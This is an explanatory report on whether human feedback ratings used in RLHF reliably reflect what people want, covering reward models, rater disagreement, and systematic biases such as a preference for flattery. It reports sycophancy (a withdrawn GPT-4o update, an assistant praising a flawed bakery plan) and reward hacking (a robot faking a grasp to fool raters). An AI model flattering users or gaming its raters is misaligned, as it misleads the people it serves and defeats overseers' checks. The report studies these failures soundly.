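# Are human feedback ratings a reliable guide to what people want?

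## How ratings are collected and used to train AI systems

Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude show people the assistant's answers, record which ones they approve of, and adjust the system so that its later answers earn more approval. Approval is a proxy, something measured in place of the thing one cares about. Pursuing a proxy can lead away from the original goal. For example, a reader who aims to read fifty pages a day may drift over some months to lighter books, because pages are easier to count than what she wanted from reading. The question is whether approval is a reliable guide to what people want, and whether it remains one after a company has trained a system to earn it.

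An assistant starts as a language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict which word comes next. Predicting the next word is a different task from answering a question helpfully. Human ratings came into use because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but people can often recognise one. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on the subject, that a main reason the method works is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

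### Who rates, and in what form

Much of the rating is paid work. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, one of the founding studies of the method, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They used a screening test to select people who were good at spotting harmful text and sensitive to the preferences of different groups. The contractors worked from detailed written instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Most of the requests came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors had to infer what a stranger had meant, and the researchers acknowledged that their guesses could differ from what the customer intended. Any two contractors agreed on which answer was better about 73% of the time.

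Collecting ratings has since become an industry, with AI companies buying them from specialist vendors. By Lambert's account, a small contract costs around $500,000 and might run for six weeks, and much of the early batches is thrown away while the buyer and vendor settle what the instructions mean.

Ordinary users also provide ratings. Many chat products put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and ChatGPT has at times shown users two answers side by side and asked which they prefer. Image generators such as Midjourney offer several pictures and record which one the user picks. Users know what they were asking for, while paid annotators can only guess, but users have no instructions and can press a button for any reason or not at all.

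A rating can be a score from 1 to 5, a thumbs up or down, or a choice between two answers. Developers mostly train on choices. Some interfaces let raters say how strongly they prefer one answer, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Developers usually reduce this to a chosen answer and a rejected one before training, which discards the strength of the preference. A choice also compares only the answers the rater was shown. Lambert points out that both may be wrong, in which case the preferred answer is just the less bad of the two.

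### From comparisons to a trained assistant

The standard way to train AI systems on human ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and shifts towards whatever scored higher. In RLHF, the reward comes from a model trained to predict human ratings, called the reward model.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed the modern form of training from human feedback, using simulated robots and Atari games. The systems needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too much for people to judge directly, so the researchers trained a predictor on a small number of human judgements and used its predictions as the reward. Contractors watched pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one,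 typically in three to five seconds. They could also call the clips equal or decline to compare them. The researchers asked for comparisons because, in some tasks, people found them easier to give than scores. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which the researchers had no obvious way to write a reward by hand.

Ouyang and colleagues applied the procedure to a general-purpose language model, GPT-3, and called the result InstructGPT. They first had annotators write good answers to about 13,000 requests and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. RLHF itself then took three steps.

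For about 33,000 requests, annotators ranked the model's answers, four to nine at a time. This saves labour because ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36.

**Fitting the reward model.** The reward model is itself a language model, altered so that it takes in a request and an answer and returns a single number. Its training rests on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the probability that a person prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

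P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

If A scores 1 point more than B, e^(−1) is about 0.37, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1/1.37, or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 2 points gives 88%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 4 and 3 give the same probability as scores of 1 and 0. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, which uses the difference between two players' points to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

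Training uses the formula to infer scores from people's choices. The scores start out arbitrary, and each human comparison produces a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice. If the model scores A 1 point above B, the penalty is about 0.31 when the annotator chooses A and 1.31 when the annotator chooses B. An algorithm adjusts the reward model to reduce the total penalty across all the comparisons, until the scores reproduce the pattern of choices as closely as they can.

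The gap between two scores therefore reflects how consistently people choose one answer over the other, not how much better it is. If two answers are identical except for a misspelt word, nearly everyone will pick the one without the mistake, so the formula assigns a wide gap to a trivial improvement. An answer with a serious error may score higher than the alternative if only a quarter of raters notice the error. The formula also doesn't include people's reasons for their choices.

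Reward models are far from perfect at predicting people's choices. In the InstructGPT study, they predicted the choices of annotators whose ratings were used to train them 72% of the time, about as often as one annotator agreed with another, and the choices of other annotators 70% of the time. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) reports that such models usually reach a maximum accuracy of 60 to 75% on comparisons held back from training.

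**Training the assistant against the reward model.** The last step involves no human raters. The assistant answers a request, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely in future. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 requests for this stage, none with human labels. The assistant's reward therefore depends on a prediction of how annotators would judge an answer, even for kinds of answer that no annotator has seen.

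Because of that gap, the researchers added a penalty to the reward for straying from the starting point. The penalty term is −β log(p/q), where p is the current assistant's probability of giving an answer, q is the imitation-trained version's probability of giving the same answer, and β sets the size of the penalty. If an answer has become ten times as likely, the penalty reduces its reward by 2.3β. This is meant to limit over-optimisation, which is training beyond the point where increases in the proxy score also increase the true score. Developers can then collect new comparisons on the improved assistant, fit a new reward model and repeat the process. A later variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the comparisons.

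The method spread because people liked the results. Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The researchers cautioned that their procedure fitted the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their annotators and themselves.

### Three readings of "what people want"

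A stated preference is one of at least three things a person might be said to want. Another is momentary approval, which is how good something seems to the rater when he gives the rating. For example, a man shows an assistant his plan to leave his job and open a bakery. The plan is weak because he has left the rent out of his monthly costs, but the assistant calls it bold and well thought through, and he presses thumbs-up.

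A year later the bakery has closed and his savings are gone. He would now rate the same answer lower, and he might have done so the same evening if somebody had pointed out that it left out the rent. This lower rating is his considered judgement, the one he would give after reflection and knowing the consequences.

His judgement of the advice may not match how well his life goes. The failed bakery might have led him to a trade he loves. He would then be better off for having had bad advice, and he could see this and still think the advice was bad. Or a friend might have lent him the rent, and he might have spent ten unhappy years running a struggling bakery without ever blaming the assistant.

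The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1973 that a person's choice and a person's preference are not the same thing, and the economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1984 that people have preferences about their own preferences. Lambert cites both in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies his textbook, to challenge the assumption that a choice between two answers reveals what the chooser wants.

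This report mainly uses people's considered judgement as its standard. This leaves the verdict to the person concerned, whereas a standard based on how well life goes would require a theory of a good life, and such theories are disputed. Researchers can also study considered judgement, at least partly, by going back to people and asking again. Momentary approval cannot be the standard because a rating would then be right by definition. Considered judgement is difficult for raters to predict because an answer's consequences usually lie in the future. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked annotators to mark potentially harmful answers, but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would end up using the text.

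### What ratings contribute in 2026

Developers have added other sources of reward to the human ratings used in the RLHF of 2022. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a second AI model does the comparing or scoring. Some companies write principles for the assistant's behaviour and train it to follow them. For mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answer against a known solution or run the code, so the reward does not depend on anyone's opinion. *RubricHub* (2026) notes that automatic checking needs a task with a clear right answer. For open-ended tasks, developers have therefore turned to rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that an AI judge applies one at a time and combines into a single reward. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), rubrics extend reward to subjects that can't be checked automatically, but the reward then depends strongly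 on the quality of the judge.

AI companies still use human ratings in training, according to their own documents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, named both RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback in its February 2026 safety report for Claude Opus 4.6. Its report for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, says the later training stages aim for behaviour in line with a written constitution, and that paid crowd workers help to improve its models through "preference selection", among other tasks. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers the same model, lists preference data among the reinforcement learning material and says the company may train on chats where a user has pressed a feedback button. It does not say how much of the preference data came from people.

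OpenAI described a similar blend a year earlier, in April 2025. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the company starts from written principles, called the Model Spec, and uses signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models how to apply them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the rewards take into account whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. An update that April added another reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please. Ryan Lowe, who helped lead the InstructGPT work and has since left OpenAI, thought it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, according to a comment reproduced in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*.

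Nobody outside the companies can say what share of preference data comes from human ratings. Lambert calls the balance between human and AI data in the latest models unknown, and reports that many newcomers skip human data altogether because of the cost. The human share has probably fallen since 2022, but counting labels understates the influence of human ratings, because they are also used to build the systems that replace them. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), human choices between research reports are used to train a model that writes rubrics, which then supply the reward. Scoring with the rubrics matched the human choice in about 65% of test cases. Errors in the human choices could pass into the rubrics, along with errors from whatever the rubric-writing model failed to learn.

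Companies also use ratings to help decide which models to release. Before a launch, OpenAI tests a candidate model on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their side-by-side choices and how much they use the model. Arena grew out of a public website where visitors choose between two anonymous answers. According to Lambert, its annual revenue reached roughly $100 million in 2026, within about eight months of starting to sell such comparisons to businesses.

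Human ratings are still used, directly or indirectly, mainly to train AI systems on tasks that have no answer key, such as giving advice, explaining things and choosing the right tone. Errors in the ratings would also be hardest to detect by other means on these tasks.

There are four main positions on how far to trust ratings. The most favourable is that ratings are noisy but good enough, because individual mistakes cancel out over many raters and systems trained this way serve people better. Critics reply that raters consistently favour whatever pleases them at the time, and that collecting more ratings does not correct this. A more radical objection is that people often have no settled preference for a rating to measure, and form one only while rating. Others accept much of the criticism but hold that the problems can be fixed, for example by asking people to rate an answer again once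 they have seen its results.

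## The view that ratings are a good enough guide

People who defend ratings argue that a developer who collects many of them, and trains on them with some restraint, will get closer to what people want than with any practical alternative. They accept that any single rating may be wrong.

### Recognising a good answer

The standard example is the simulated robot's backflip, which Christiano and colleagues taught with 900 comparisons in under an hour. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), members of the same team describe a backflip as "simple to judge but challenging to specify". They had spent two hours writing a formula that multiplied the robot's backward roll by a weighted sum of its height, the effort of its joints and its backward slide. The robot trained on the formula did flip, but in their view much less elegantly than the one trained on comparisons.

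The researchers made the comparisons themselves and knew what they were looking for, so the backflip is weak evidence about ordinary raters. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) gives a different impression by listing the backflip among the things a non-expert can teach.

In a stricter test, contractors supplied most of the human ratings. The researchers hid the numerical scores for eight simulated robot tasks from the system and let it learn from comparisons alone. After about 700 comparisons, it performed nearly as well as a system trained on the score. On most tasks, a human comparison was at least half as useful as one from a program that applied the hidden score without error. Results on Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. On Qbert, the system never cleared the first level, possibly because very short clips of that game are hard to follow.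 On the driving game Enduro, it did better than a system trained on the game's own score, because raters gave it credit for getting closer to other cars before it could overtake them.

Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred a small version of InstructGPT to a far larger GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 an opening text designed to get it to follow instructions. The reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

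These figures are partly circular, because the contractors whose choices trained the reward model also judged the outcome. The researchers therefore hired a second group who had supplied no training data, and its members preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. New raters can still share the old ones' weaknesses, so the checks on facts are stronger evidence. On tasks where an answer should contain only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, which was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 model of the same size, even though raters preferred its answers to those of the much larger GPT-3.

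The method then became standard. According to Lambert, Meta's Llama 2 went through 14 stages of preference data collection, and he considers such data so rich that it is difficult to replace. Later models are harder to use as evidence because ratings are now only one of several sources of reward. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as a document for colleagues at Anthropic, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned", but ratings can explain only part of that result.

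Jan Leike, who worked on both the 2017 study and InstructGPT, argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that judging work is easier than producing it in most fields. Football spectators can see who is winning without being able to play, and buyers can compare smartphones they could never build. His most detailed case is NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours by his estimate, and reviewing it takes about 12 hours in all, yet review committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because if a conference accepts a quarter of its papers, two committees choosing at random would agree 62.5% of the time.

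Leike also gives exceptions, such as nutritional supplements. Buyers can't tell whether a supplement works without laboratory equipment, so they take it and see how they feel, and the market is full of poor products. Advice on opening a bakery is probably more like the supplement than the football match.

A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* objects that selecting whatever looks good to a reviewer also rewards whatever fools the reviewer. OpenAI describes an early experiment in which this happened. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth. Defenders of ratings take this as showing that people can find and correct such failures, though the correction depended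 on somebody noticing that the robot was not holding anything.

### Disagreement as random error

Raters often disagree. In the first group of InstructGPT raters, people agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and in the second group about 77%. Defenders of ratings put most of this disagreement down to random error. They say raters skim, misread, get tired or press the wrong button, and that these mistakes are as likely to favour one answer as the other.

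Suppose 25 people compare the same two answers, and each independently has a 65% chance of picking the better one. The majority is right whenever at least 13 of them are. The chance that exactly k of them are right is

C(25, k) × 0.65^k × 0.35^(25−k)

where C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 25. Adding this up for every k from 13 to 25 gives about 94%. With three raters the figure is 72%, with five it is 76%, and with 101 it is over 99%. The French mathematician Condorcet published the general result in 1785.

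The calculation assumes that raters' errors are independent, so that one rater's mistake makes another's no more likely. If all 25 raters always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 65% of the time, the same as a single rater. If some attractive feature of the worse answer misleads most people, so that each has only a 35% chance of being right, the majority is right about 6% of the time, and adding raters lowers that figure further. Critics of ratings think such shared errors are common.

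Agreement rates give a rough idea of how accurate individual raters are. Two independent raters who are each right with probability p agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², because they agree when both are right and when both are wrong. An agreement rate of 73% implies that each is right about 84% of the time, well above the 65% in the example. But this again assumes independence. People who make the same mistake also agree, so a high agreement rate could come from accuracy or from a shared error.

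Developers seldom have several people vote on each comparison. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each. The reward model averages over these choices because it is fitted to tens of thousands of them at once, so one careless choice counts for little against many careful choices about similar answers. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for carelessness by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which turns a predicted probability P into 0.9P + 0.05. The predicted probability of a rater's choice therefore never exceeds 95%, and a slip on an obvious comparison can't distort the scores very much.

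In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues tested how much of this noise a reward model removes. They trained the model on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, then asked raters to make small edits that improved a summary. The model preferred the edited version 83% of the time, and a separate group of people did so 84% of the time. When the researchers made a summary false by swapping the roles of the people in it, the model preferred the original 97% of the time. The model had evidently learned something about quality from noisy choices, but it had also acquired a bias towards length. When the improvement made the summary shorter, the model preferred it only 63% of the time, against 76% for people.

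In an earlier project, raters thought the summaries were good but the researchers thought they were poor, and averaging the ratings could not have solved this. Stiennon and colleagues responded by giving raters detailed instructions, answering their questions and sending them regular feedback. Their raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other. Raters can therefore learn to apply somebody else's standard, but this doesn't show that the standard is what users want.

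### Authority over one's own wants

Suppose a woman asks for a blunt letter of complaint and gives a thumbs-up to a blunt one. A company that trains its assistant to write gentler letters owes her a reason. She probably knows better than anyone else what she wants from the letter, so her rating is the best evidence available. Even if she is wrong about that, she should get to decide how blunt the letter is, because it is hers.

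In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that the most ordinary person knows far more about his own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can, and that society should leave him to decide what concerns only himself. Mill allowed an exception: if a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river.

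The man with the bakery plan is in a similar position. He is the authority on whether he wants to be a baker, but not on whether his monthly costs include rent. His thumbs-up reflected both his wish and a mistake about his costs, and an assistant can point out the rent without questioning the wish. Defenders of ratings can accept this, but they would add that the burden of proof is on whoever sets a rating aside. That person should be able to name the fact the rater missed and have grounds for thinking the rater would welcome the correction, rather than rely on a general suspicion that people enjoy flattery.

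The argument applies to fewer ratings than it may seem to. The InstructGPT contractors were rating answers to customers' requests, and they had no special authority on what the customers wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and that their choices also reflected the researchers' instructions and being paid for the work. The customers' interests could also differ from those of the people using their products. For example, a customer might want users to spend as long as possible on its platform.

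This argument is also in tension with the one from averaging. If 24 people prefer gentle letters and one prefers blunt ones, that one person hasn't made a mistake for the majority to correct. Treating disagreement as noise overrides the minority without giving them a reason. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, its members' ratings might deserve more weight. They also suggest training models that can adapt to different groups' preferences. Stiennon and colleagues recommend hiring raters from the groups that a system affects.

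The argument from authority is strongest when users rate answers to their own requests on matters of taste, where there are few facts to get wrong. It gives much less support to a single reward model trained on the pooled choices of paid strangers.

### What else developers could use

Nobody has an error-free measure of what people want, so defenders of ratings compare them with the other signals a developer could use. For summaries, the usual automatic measure was ROUGE, which counts how many words and phrases a summary shares with one that a person wrote. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE matched raters' preferences about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained only to imitate human examples. The figure fell to about 50%, no better than chance, on summaries from a model trained on ratings. When the researchers selected summaries for high ROUGE scores, quality stopped improving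 sooner, and at a much lower level, than when they selected for high reward model scores.

Imitation is a more serious alternative, since developers can train a model to copy good answers without any ratings. Stiennon and colleagues compared the two methods by measuring how often people preferred a model's summary to the one the Reddit user had written. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on ratings 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation-trained model ten times its size. Some of this advantage arose because the models trained on ratings wrote longer summaries. After a correction for length, people still preferred the summaries of a larger model trained on ratings about 65% of the time.

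Ouyang and colleagues got similar results with a wider range of requests. InstructGPT beat their imitation-trained model about 73% of the time. Versions of GPT-3 that they trained on FLAN and T0, two large collections of language tasks with known answers, beat the same model less than 30% of the time. The researchers thought this was because such collections favour tasks that are easy to mark. Classifying texts and answering questions made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

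Raters judged all of these contests, which favours the models trained on ratings. The comparison with imitation is also not quite fair, because Stiennon and colleagues spent thousands of hours of raters' time collecting ratings and acknowledge that they could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality written examples. Their results justify preferring ratings to ROUGE, but don't show how well imitation would do with the same budget.

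### What defenders concede, and what would prove them wrong

OpenAI acknowledged in 2017 that the method is only as good as the rater's sense of what looks right. Leike expects models to learn eventually to fool their raters, but defends ratings as a measure that developers can usefully optimise "for a while" before they need a better one. Optimising with restraint means keeping the trained model close to its starting point, collecting new ratings as it changes and stopping before over-optimisation sets in. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, with no new ones later, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept the same rally going indefinitely.

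How reliable ratings need to be also depends on the stakes. Stiennon and colleagues point out that a mistake in a summary is easy to notice and does little harm. They expect the mistakes of more capable systems to be harder to spot and more serious. An error rate that is acceptable for summaries of Reddit posts might be too high for medical advice.

Examples of bad ratings do not refute this view, because its defenders expect them. Critics need to show that the errors remain after averaging. One way is to ask people to rate an answer, tell them later what came of it, and ask them to rate it again. If about as many ratings rise as fall, the first ratings were noisy but not biased. If ratings of flattering answers mostly fall, the first ratings were biased in favor of flattery, and collecting more of them would not have helped. On questions with known answers, researchers can check whether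 a majority of 25 does as well as the formula predicts.

Even if ratings turned out to be fairly accurate, the comparative claim would fail if another method produced, at a similar cost, an assistant that people judged better on reflection. The defence would also fail if, at the strength of training developers normally use, people's considered judgement of an assistant got worse while its ratings were still rising.

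## The view that ratings err in a consistent direction

Critics of ratings accept that individual slips cancel out over many raters. They object to mistakes that most people make in the same direction, such as liking an answer better because it praises them. They could cite cases in which a salesman or a manipulative app exploits people's weaknesses, but a defender could then blame the manipulator rather than the measure. Measures that people choose for themselves are a better test. For example, someone who counts the pages she reads isn't trying to fool herself, and nobody else profits from the count.

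### Counting pages

Suppose a woman has an hour a day for reading. She is reading a dense history at 20 pages an hour, and she also owns a thriller she would read at 60. She wants to understand the period the history covers, and she sets a target of 40 pages a day to keep herself reading.

As long as she reads only the history, pages are a good measure. If she gets through 10 pages she has read for half an hour, and if she gets through 30 she has read for an hour and a half. But she can't reach 40 pages of the history without a second hour that she doesn't have. With the thriller she gets there in 40 minutes. If she divides the hour and gives a fraction h of it to the history, her total for the day is

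20h + 60(1 − h) = 60 − 40h

This is at least 40 only if h is at most one half, so the target allows at most 30 minutes of history. If she raises the target to 50 pages, it allows at most 15 minutes, and at 60 pages it allows none.

The number of pages she reads is her speed multiplied by her reading time. Within one book her speed hardly changes, so more pages mean more time spent reading. But once the hour is fixed and the target guides her choice of book, more pages mean an easier book. If she had checked her measure before adopting it, by comparing her good and bad days with the history, she would have found that it worked perfectly.

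The Millions' *Why I'll Never Read a Book a Week Ever Again* (2019) is a first-hand account of something similar. The writer had read 40 books the year before and set a goal of 52 for 2019. She logged them on Goodreads, which tells readers whether they are ahead of or behind their yearly goal. After a 700-page book took her three weeks, she chose much shorter books for her next few. To avoid falling behind, she also finished books she had felt lukewarm about from the first chapters, which she would once have abandoned. She loves long novels and wished she had read more of them that year. One benefit of the goal was that she began reading in the morning instead of looking at her phone.

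More than 8.9 million people set such goals for the 2024 Goodreads challenge, according to Sharon's *100 Short New Books to Supercharge Your 2024 Reading Challenge* (2024), a post on the site. Cybil suggested in an earlier Goodreads post, *88 Short New Books to Help You Crush Your 2022 Reading Challenge* (2022), that members who had fallen behind could switch to shorter books. Sharon listed books under 250 pages in *100 Very Short Books to Help You Finish Your 2025 Reading Challenge* (2025), but added that members could also lower their goal.

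It is harder to say how many participants take the shortcut. *Investigating the effects of Goodreads' challenges on individuals' reading habits* (Jafari, Sabri and Bahrak, 2020) analysed about 3.25 million challenges from 2011 to 2019. The median pledge was 25 books and the median result was 13, so falling behind is normal. The researchers could compare years with and without a challenge for 787 users, 81% of whom logged more books on average in the challenge years. Jafari and colleagues point out that these users may only have recorded their reading more carefully. They may also have joined in years when they already meant to read a lot. The researchers collected page counts but compared only the number of books, so their results don't show whether the books got shorter.

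Counting people's output can make them produce more but take less care over what isn't counted. For *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* (2016), Etkin had 105 students colour in simple shapes for ten minutes, and showed some of them, chosen at random, a running count of the shapes they had finished. The students knew that their pay did not depend on speed. Those who saw the count coloured 8.7 shapes on average, compared with 6.9 for the others, but they used fewer colours per shape, and independent judges thought their drawings less creative. They also enjoyed the task less, at 4.6 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.1, although this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

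In another of the six experiments, 310 students read an extract from a book for eight minutes. Those who could see how many pages they had read got through 16.1 pages, compared with 13.4 for the others. Among students given no particular introduction to the task, seeing the page count lowered enjoyment from 6.0 to 5.2. When Etkin introduced reading as useful and educational, this drop disappeared, which fits her explanation that counting makes a pleasure feel like work. In a smaller experiment, 27% of students who could check their page count chose to keep reading afterwards, compared with 48% of those who couldn't, but with 33 students in each group, the difference was only seven people.

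Most people don't foresee that measuring an activity can make it less enjoyable. When Etkin offered people a count of their steps, 88% wanted it, and 74% of those she offered a page count wanted that. On average, they predicted that counting steps would make walking more enjoyable and that counting pages would make no difference to reading. In her experiments, counting made both activities less enjoyable. If most people wrongly expect a measure to be harmless, asking more people won't correct the error.

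Two details limit how far these results apply to the woman with the history. All the students read the same extract, so nobody could switch to an easier book. When Etkin told half of another 300 participants to read as many pages as possible, the page count slightly increased their enjoyment, though the evidence for this was weak. A reader with a firm target may therefore enjoy seeing her page count rise, in which case the target would lead her to give up the history but she would still enjoy her reading.

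### Choosing for tonight and choosing for later

A rating is less crude than a page count because it is a person's verdict on the whole answer and can reflect anything they notice. But people's overall verdicts also change systematically depending on when they give them, as studies of film choice show with the same people and the same films.

Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999), in *Mixing virtue and vice*, distinguish vices, which are slightly rewarding now but do a lot of harm later, from virtues, which are slightly unpleasant now but do a lot of good later. They had people choose from a list of films that included serious films, such as *Schindler's List*, and light comedies. About two thirds of people picked a light film to watch that evening, but well under half did when choosing for a date a week or two off.

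Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, looked for the same pattern in four months of rentals by paying customers of an online DVD service. Customers ordered discs in advance and kept them as long as they liked. The researchers separated films people feel they should watch, such as documentaries, from films they want to watch, such as action films. The same customer kept the "should" films significantly longer. Customers who rented a documentary before an action film were also more likely to send the action film back first. The gap narrowed as customers gained experience with the service, which Milkman and colleagues take as a sign that people may learn to allow for their own impatience.

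In both studies, people's choices for tonight differed from their choices for next week in a consistent direction, towards comedies and away from documentaries. If the choices for tonight were only noisier, they would shift towards documentaries as often as towards comedies. Neither study shows which choice was the mistake. Someone who leaves a documentary unwatched for a month may be choosing well each evening and may have overestimated how much he wants to watch documentaries.

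Social media offers better evidence on that point, because researchers have let people limit their own use. *Digital Addiction* (2022), by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, reports an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. Some of them received an app feature that let them set daily limits on their use of social media and similar apps. Nobody paid them to set limits, yet the feature reduced their use of these apps by about 16%. Using a model fitted to this and other results, the economists estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. The figure depends on the model's assumptions, but if it is right, time spent on an app is a fairly good guide to what people want from it but overstates how much they want to use it.

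### The same measure in someone else's hands

The woman with the page target has nobody working against her, but Amazon used the same measure to pay other people. In July 2015 it began paying authors in its subscription library, Kindle Unlimited, for each page that subscribers read. Until then, authors had earned a set amount per loan once the reader was a tenth of the way through, which favoured very short books because a thirty-page booklet reached that point after three pages. Paying per page was meant to reward books that held people's attention, and it probably often did, but it also rewarded length. Some publishers padded their books with recycled stories. Others put a link near the front that took readers straight to the back, because Amazon's system counted every page up to the furthest one reached.

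The woman had an easier book within reach, and she might notice after a few months how her reading had changed. Writers whose income depends on page counts have a reason to look for whatever raises them, and some found methods that Amazon had not thought of. Training an AI system on ratings is more like the writers' search than the woman's drift, because it tries out many answers. If some trick raises the score, training can find it even if nobody meant to deceive.

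The management scholar Steven Kerr described many such cases in his 1975 paper *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. Universities hope that professors will teach well but promote them for their publications. Orphanages exist to place children in homes, but a director whose budget and standing depend on how many children live there has a reason to make adoption difficult. The professors and directors respond sensibly to their rewards, and the fault lies with whoever set them. Kerr blamed this folly partly on a fascination with objective criteria and an overemphasis on behaviour that is easy to see.

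In the same year, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, made the remark about British monetary policy that became Goodhart's law. Governments had noticed stable relationships between the quantity of money and other parts of the economy, and hoped to steer the economy by controlling that quantity. Goodhart observed that such statistical regularities tend to collapse when a government tries to use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about university audits in 1997, gave the law its familiar form, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. Kerr and Goodhart both had in mind one party trying to steer another, but the page target shows that a measure can fail in the same way when only one person is involved.

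### Three parts of a rating

The critics' general claim fits on one line:

rating = true worth + shared error + random error

Here, an answer's true worth means the score a rater would give it after careful thought. Shared error is the amount that most raters add to that score, or most subtract from it, for a particular answer. Averaging n people's ratings of an answer reduces the random error in proportion to 1/√n, so the average of 100 ratings has a tenth of the random error of a single rating, but averaging doesn't reduce the shared error.

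Suppose that an honest reply to the man with the bakery plan deserves 7 out of 10 and a flattering one deserves 5, but that flattery adds 3 points to the ratings people give on the spot. With enough ratings, the averages will settle near 7 for the honest reply and 8 for the flattering one. If individual ratings vary around these figures with a standard deviation of 2 points, the honest reply will score higher 36% of the time when each reply is rated once, 4% of the time when 25 ratings of each are averaged, and almost never when 100 are. Collecting more ratings therefore makes the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion that the flattering reply is better.

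Some errors that raters share do no harm. If everybody gives every answer 2 points too many, the order of the answers stays the same. A bias can also be too small to change the order. If flattery added only 1 point, the honest reply would still win by 7 to 6. This helps to reconcile the critics' case with the success of InstructGPT. An answer that follows the request is so much better than one that ignores it that raters can have quite large biases and still pick the right one. The same biases may decide the outcome when both answers are competent and differ only in how frank they are. Developers presumably face more of these close comparisons as their assistants improve.

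A reward model cannot distinguish the quality of a response from errors that raters share, because both affect the choices it learns to predict. If raters consistently favour flattery, a model that predicts their choices accurately will also score flattery higher.

Most raters will make the same error only if they share a cause for it, and critics suggest several. One is that people judge what they can see. Length, tidy layout and a confident tone are all visible on the page, but a rater has to think of the missing rent himself. The bias towards length in Stiennon and colleagues' reward model is a mild example.

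Timing is another source of consistent error. An immediate rating can reflect only the consequences that have already arrived or that the rater foresees, and the drawbacks of good advice often come before its benefits. The film choices suggest that people lean towards the early reward even when they know what the later one is.

People also tend to like praise, and someone proud of their plan will find praise of it perceptive. Some people are too hard on themselves and distrust compliments, so this error isn't universal. But averaging would remove it only if the people who mark flattery down balanced those who mark it up.

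Effort can also skew ratings. Checking an answer takes time, and hurried users and contractors with many comparisons to get through have little of it, so they may not check an answer that reads smoothly. If an assistant replied to the bakery plan with four questions about costs, the man would have to work out the answers. A finished plan with his name at the top would require no work from him. The thriller likewise takes less effort to read than the history.

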